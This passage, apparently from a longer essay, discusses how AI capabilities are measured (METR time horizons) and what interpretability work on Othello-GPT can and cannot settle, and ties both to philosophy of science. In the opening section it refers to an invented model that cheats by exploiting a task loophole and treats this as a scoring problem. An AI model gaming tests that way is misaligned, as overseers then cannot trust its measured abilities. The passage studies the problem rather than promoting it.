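Much of the intervals' width comes from the shortage of long tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and METR later found that estimated lengths can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

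A test also needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Repeating the existing tasks helps less than it would if runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either passed a task on every run or failed it on every run in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

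None of this would make the three rules for cheating produce the same estimate. If METR ran the invented model a million times and the proportions stayed the same, the estimates would still be 4, 6.3 and 50 hours, with almost no margin of error.

METR could resolve part of the disagreement by closing the loophole, stating the rules more clearly and running the same task again. The results would show roughly how often the model succeeds when it can't cheat, which is the unknown *c*. They could not show whether finding the loophole should have counted as success. The employer and the person worried about security could agree on what happened in every run and still want different numbers, because they are asking about different abilities.

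### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR has since changed what it measures. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing conceptual arguments. In November it published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

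Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new set, which includes far longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended work. Progress continued exponentially on some capabilities, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still improved, reaching "borderline above the bar" where those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can't find the answer to a design task in a hidden file, because a researcher judges the result, but researchers may judge it differently, which introduces a new source of disagreement in place of the old one.

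The choice of tasks can matter as much as the treatment of cheating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we take three and six hours as typical lengths and fit METR's curve, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. That is far below the lowest estimate for Sol, though the agents may have used a different model. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. More tasks like those in METR's original set would make its estimates more precise, but would not show how well a model does the work OpenAI's researchers give it.

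## Othello-GPT: whether looking inside a model settles the question

METR had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol mostly by its output. When two explanations fit the same answers, researchers might be able to tell which is true by reading and changing the numbers inside the neural network. The best-known attempt used a small network trained on the board game Othello.

### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc, although anyone can work it out by replaying the moves on a board.

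Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, using 20 million games of random legal moves. It has the same design as a language model, but its vocabulary has only 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

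The network hadn't just memorized the games. The researchers trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. In games that began with the fourth, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

Two explanations remained. Othello-GPT might compute where the discs are and use that to determine which moves are legal. Or it might have learned many local rules about sequences of moves, such as which squares usually become legal after a move to A4, without representing the board. A network with enough of these rules would also rarely make an illegal move.

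### Reading the board from the activations

Each layer of Othello-GPT represents every move as 512 numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate classifiers, to predict from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

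But the probe may have calculated the board itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could do this from activations that merely record the moves. Li and colleagues checked this by probing an untrained copy of the network. The nonlinear probe got about 25% of the squares wrong on that copy, so it couldn't calculate the board without the network's training.

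Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was much more accurate when trained to label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. It labelled up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the colours.

Arithmetic explains the difference. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if neither is true. A linear probe gives each of these two facts a weight and adds them up, so its scores for "both" and "neither" have the same total as its scores for "only the first" and "only the second". It therefore can't score both black cases above both white ones. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no accurate picture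 of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can easily project their own categories onto a model.

Part of the board is also easy to predict, because someone who remembered who had played each square and ignored all captures would still get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the accuracy of this method as a floor and measures how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score a probe closes. The linear probe for the players' own discs was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap, so the activations also reflect the captures.

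Other networks give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the probes for different squares share structure, which suggests that the model's representation of the board is more organised than 64 separate facts.

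### Changing the board from inside

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. A spam filter's activations might show what language an e-mail is in, although its classification doesn't depend on the language. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, and then let the network finish its calculation.

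The edited board had a slightly different set of legal moves. If it had ten, the researchers took the ten moves the network rated most probable and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left only 0.02 errors.

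Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and the edit reduced the errors on these from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain if the network has only rules about sequences of moves, because no legal sequence leads to those positions. The network represents the board, and its choice of moves depends on that representation.

### The local rules come back

This doesn't show how the network works out the board. A person would update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't go through the moves one at a time.

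Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules. One neuron responds when somebody has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is wrong if one of those discs belongs to the player about to move, in which case later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in just three of the layers detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network has a large collection of independent rules, although they could not rule out that it also has a single compact method.

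The local rules turned out to be part of how the network builds and uses its board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then predicting legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often reaches the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Most of the empty squares may be legal late in the game, so a simpler method could be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. The network apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves.

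### Is the board coherent?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether networks like this one treat their world consistently. They describe a game as a system with a finite number of states, like Moore's sealed boxes, and their tests use only the network's predictions.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows that predicting legal moves can take very little knowledge. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

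Vafa and colleagues' own tests have two parts. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions and a continuation is legal in only one, the network should allow it only there (distinction). The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games did badly, and for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it did not allow the same continuations. When Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to make unexpected moves, the championship version failed immediately, while the random-game version made almost no mistakes.

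The nonlinear probe had also read about 90% of the squares correctly from the championship version, so a model can be incoherent even when a probe reads the board from it fairly accurately. The poor results may have other causes too. The championship version was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other version, and it also learned which moves experts choose. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the network gives it more than a minimum probability, so their test can mistake a legal move that no expert would play for one the network treats as illegal.

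They found the same pattern in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. These networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached. In the last two columns of the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
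| Shortest paths with varied distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low scores predicted a failure that the probe had given little reason to expect. The network trained on shortest paths gave a valid route 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 66% of its routes were valid, and with 10% of the turns replaced, only 6% were. The network trained on random walks still gave valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a further test, in which a model is trained on small invented datasets that obey the rules of the supposed world and then checked to see whether it extrapolates according to those rules.

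### What an intervention leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often claim more about the insides of models than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together, finding out what happens when we change one, and knowing what would have happened in a particular case if we had changed it.

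Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict from some activations whether the model will refuse. This doesn't show that those activations cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might cause both. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they do have an effect, at least on the prompts tested. But other mechanisms might also affect refusal, and the change might not work against new attempts to get around the refusals. Saying what would have stopped a particular successful attempt requires further assumptions about how the parts of the model affect each other.

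Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind, and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. By this standard, the Othello edits show that changing certain activations changes the network's moves in the positions tested, but not that the network has only one internal representation of the board or that its moves always depend on it.

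Several explanations of a network can remain possible even when we can see everything inside it. Suppose a network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Its four inner units are EITHER, BOTH, LEFT ONLY and RIGHT ONLY, and each switches on in the situation it is named after. The output adds EITHER, LEFT ONLY and RIGHT ONLY, subtracts BOTH, and switches on if the total is at least 1.

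| Inputs that are on | EITHER | BOTH | LEFT ONLY | RIGHT ONLY | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | on |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

A circuit is a part of a network that can give the right output without the rest. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four units to keep, and 6 of them give the right output for every input. Two of the six fail if any unit is removed: EITHER with BOTH, and LEFT ONLY with RIGHT ONLY. These two circuits share no units. The first suggests that the network checks that at least one input is on but not both, while the second suggests that it looks for either input on its own.

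A researcher who switches off one unit at a time, for as long as the network keeps working, will end up with one of these pairs, depending on the order. If the researcher instead looks for units that the full network can't do without, BOTH is the only one. Without it, the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small networks they trained on logical functions of this kind. They listed every candidate explanation and found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

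Internal evidence can therefore resolve some cases of underdetermination but not others. It refuted the claim that Othello-GPT has no internal board, which the model's legal moves alone had not done. It would also expose Block's list of stored conversations. But people arguing about the invented network already know all its units and connections, so they can only disagree about which shorter description counts as the explanation. Further measurements won't help unless people first say what the explanation is for. Someone repairing the network needs to know that it fails without BOTH, while someone who wants a smaller network can use either pair.

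### Can anyone observe an activation?

Van Fraassen holds that we observe only what we can perceive with our unaided senses. On that view, nobody observes a model's activations, only numbers on a screen. But Dellsén points out in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that a constructive empiricist could also count as observable whatever we detect with widely available and reliable microscopes.

He also thinks the line can move. A community might admit beings with better senses, or its members might improve their ability to observe. Instruments can extend the range of something we already observe, such as size, or let us detect something new, such as magnetic fields. He calls the second kind observational augmentation, and reading a network's activations would presumably be an example.

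Dellsén turns this into an objection to constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only to be right about observable things. Rosen had argued against a more cautious view, on which science aims only to be right about what people have actually observed. On that view, an archaeologist whose theory fits every urn found so far should destroy the last unexplored site, because a new urn could only prove the theory wrong. Dellsén argues that constructive empiricism has a similar problem. On its standard, making more things observable can turn a successful theory into a failure, so scientists would have a reason not to improve their instruments. Realists have no such reason, because for them a theory that fails this way was already false.

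To apply the argument to language models, suppose a theory is right about every answer a model would give but wrong about its activations. The theory is empirically adequate if only answers count as observable, but not if activations count too. Someone who cared only about empirical adequacy would then have a reason not to look inside the model, which seems absurd.

An empiricist could answer that science with new instruments is a different activity with a different standard, just as chess would be a different game if stalemate counted as a win. Dellsén replies that a player who knows the rules are about to change will prepare for the new ones. An empiricist could also say that science has a second aim, to make more things observable. Dellsén thinks realists can explain this aim as a way of finding out the truth, but empiricists can't explain it. He still isn't sure his objection is a genuine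 problem.

Gava (2024), in a reply also called *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, answers that nobody can ever know that a theory is empirically adequate, so nobody has a known success to protect. Realists keep doing experiments even though their theory might already be true, and empiricists have no more reason to stop. He adds that on van Fraassen's view, instruments produce new observable things, such as images and readings, and an empirically adequate theory must also be right about those.

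This second reply works particularly well for activations, because they reach researchers as printed numbers. Someone who claimed in 2022 that Othello-GPT had no internal board, and therefore expected edits to its activations to leave its moves unchanged, was wrong about moves that anyone could read on a screen. The reply works whether the researchers observed the activations or only the printout.

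Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, apply constructive empiricism to models whose workings are hard to follow. They propose that researchers build a simpler, readable model that agrees with the original on every available observation, and revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. The researchers must say in advance what counts as an observation, and may include measurements from inside the original. This standard is weaker than van Fraassen's empirical adequacy, which also covers observations nobody has made.

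Even an empiricist who counts every activation as observable can't use the activations to choose between the two circuits in the invented network, because both accounts imply the same activations and the same effects of switching off each unit. The empiricist can accept the whole table and use whichever circuit is more convenient, without a belief about which one is the network's real method.
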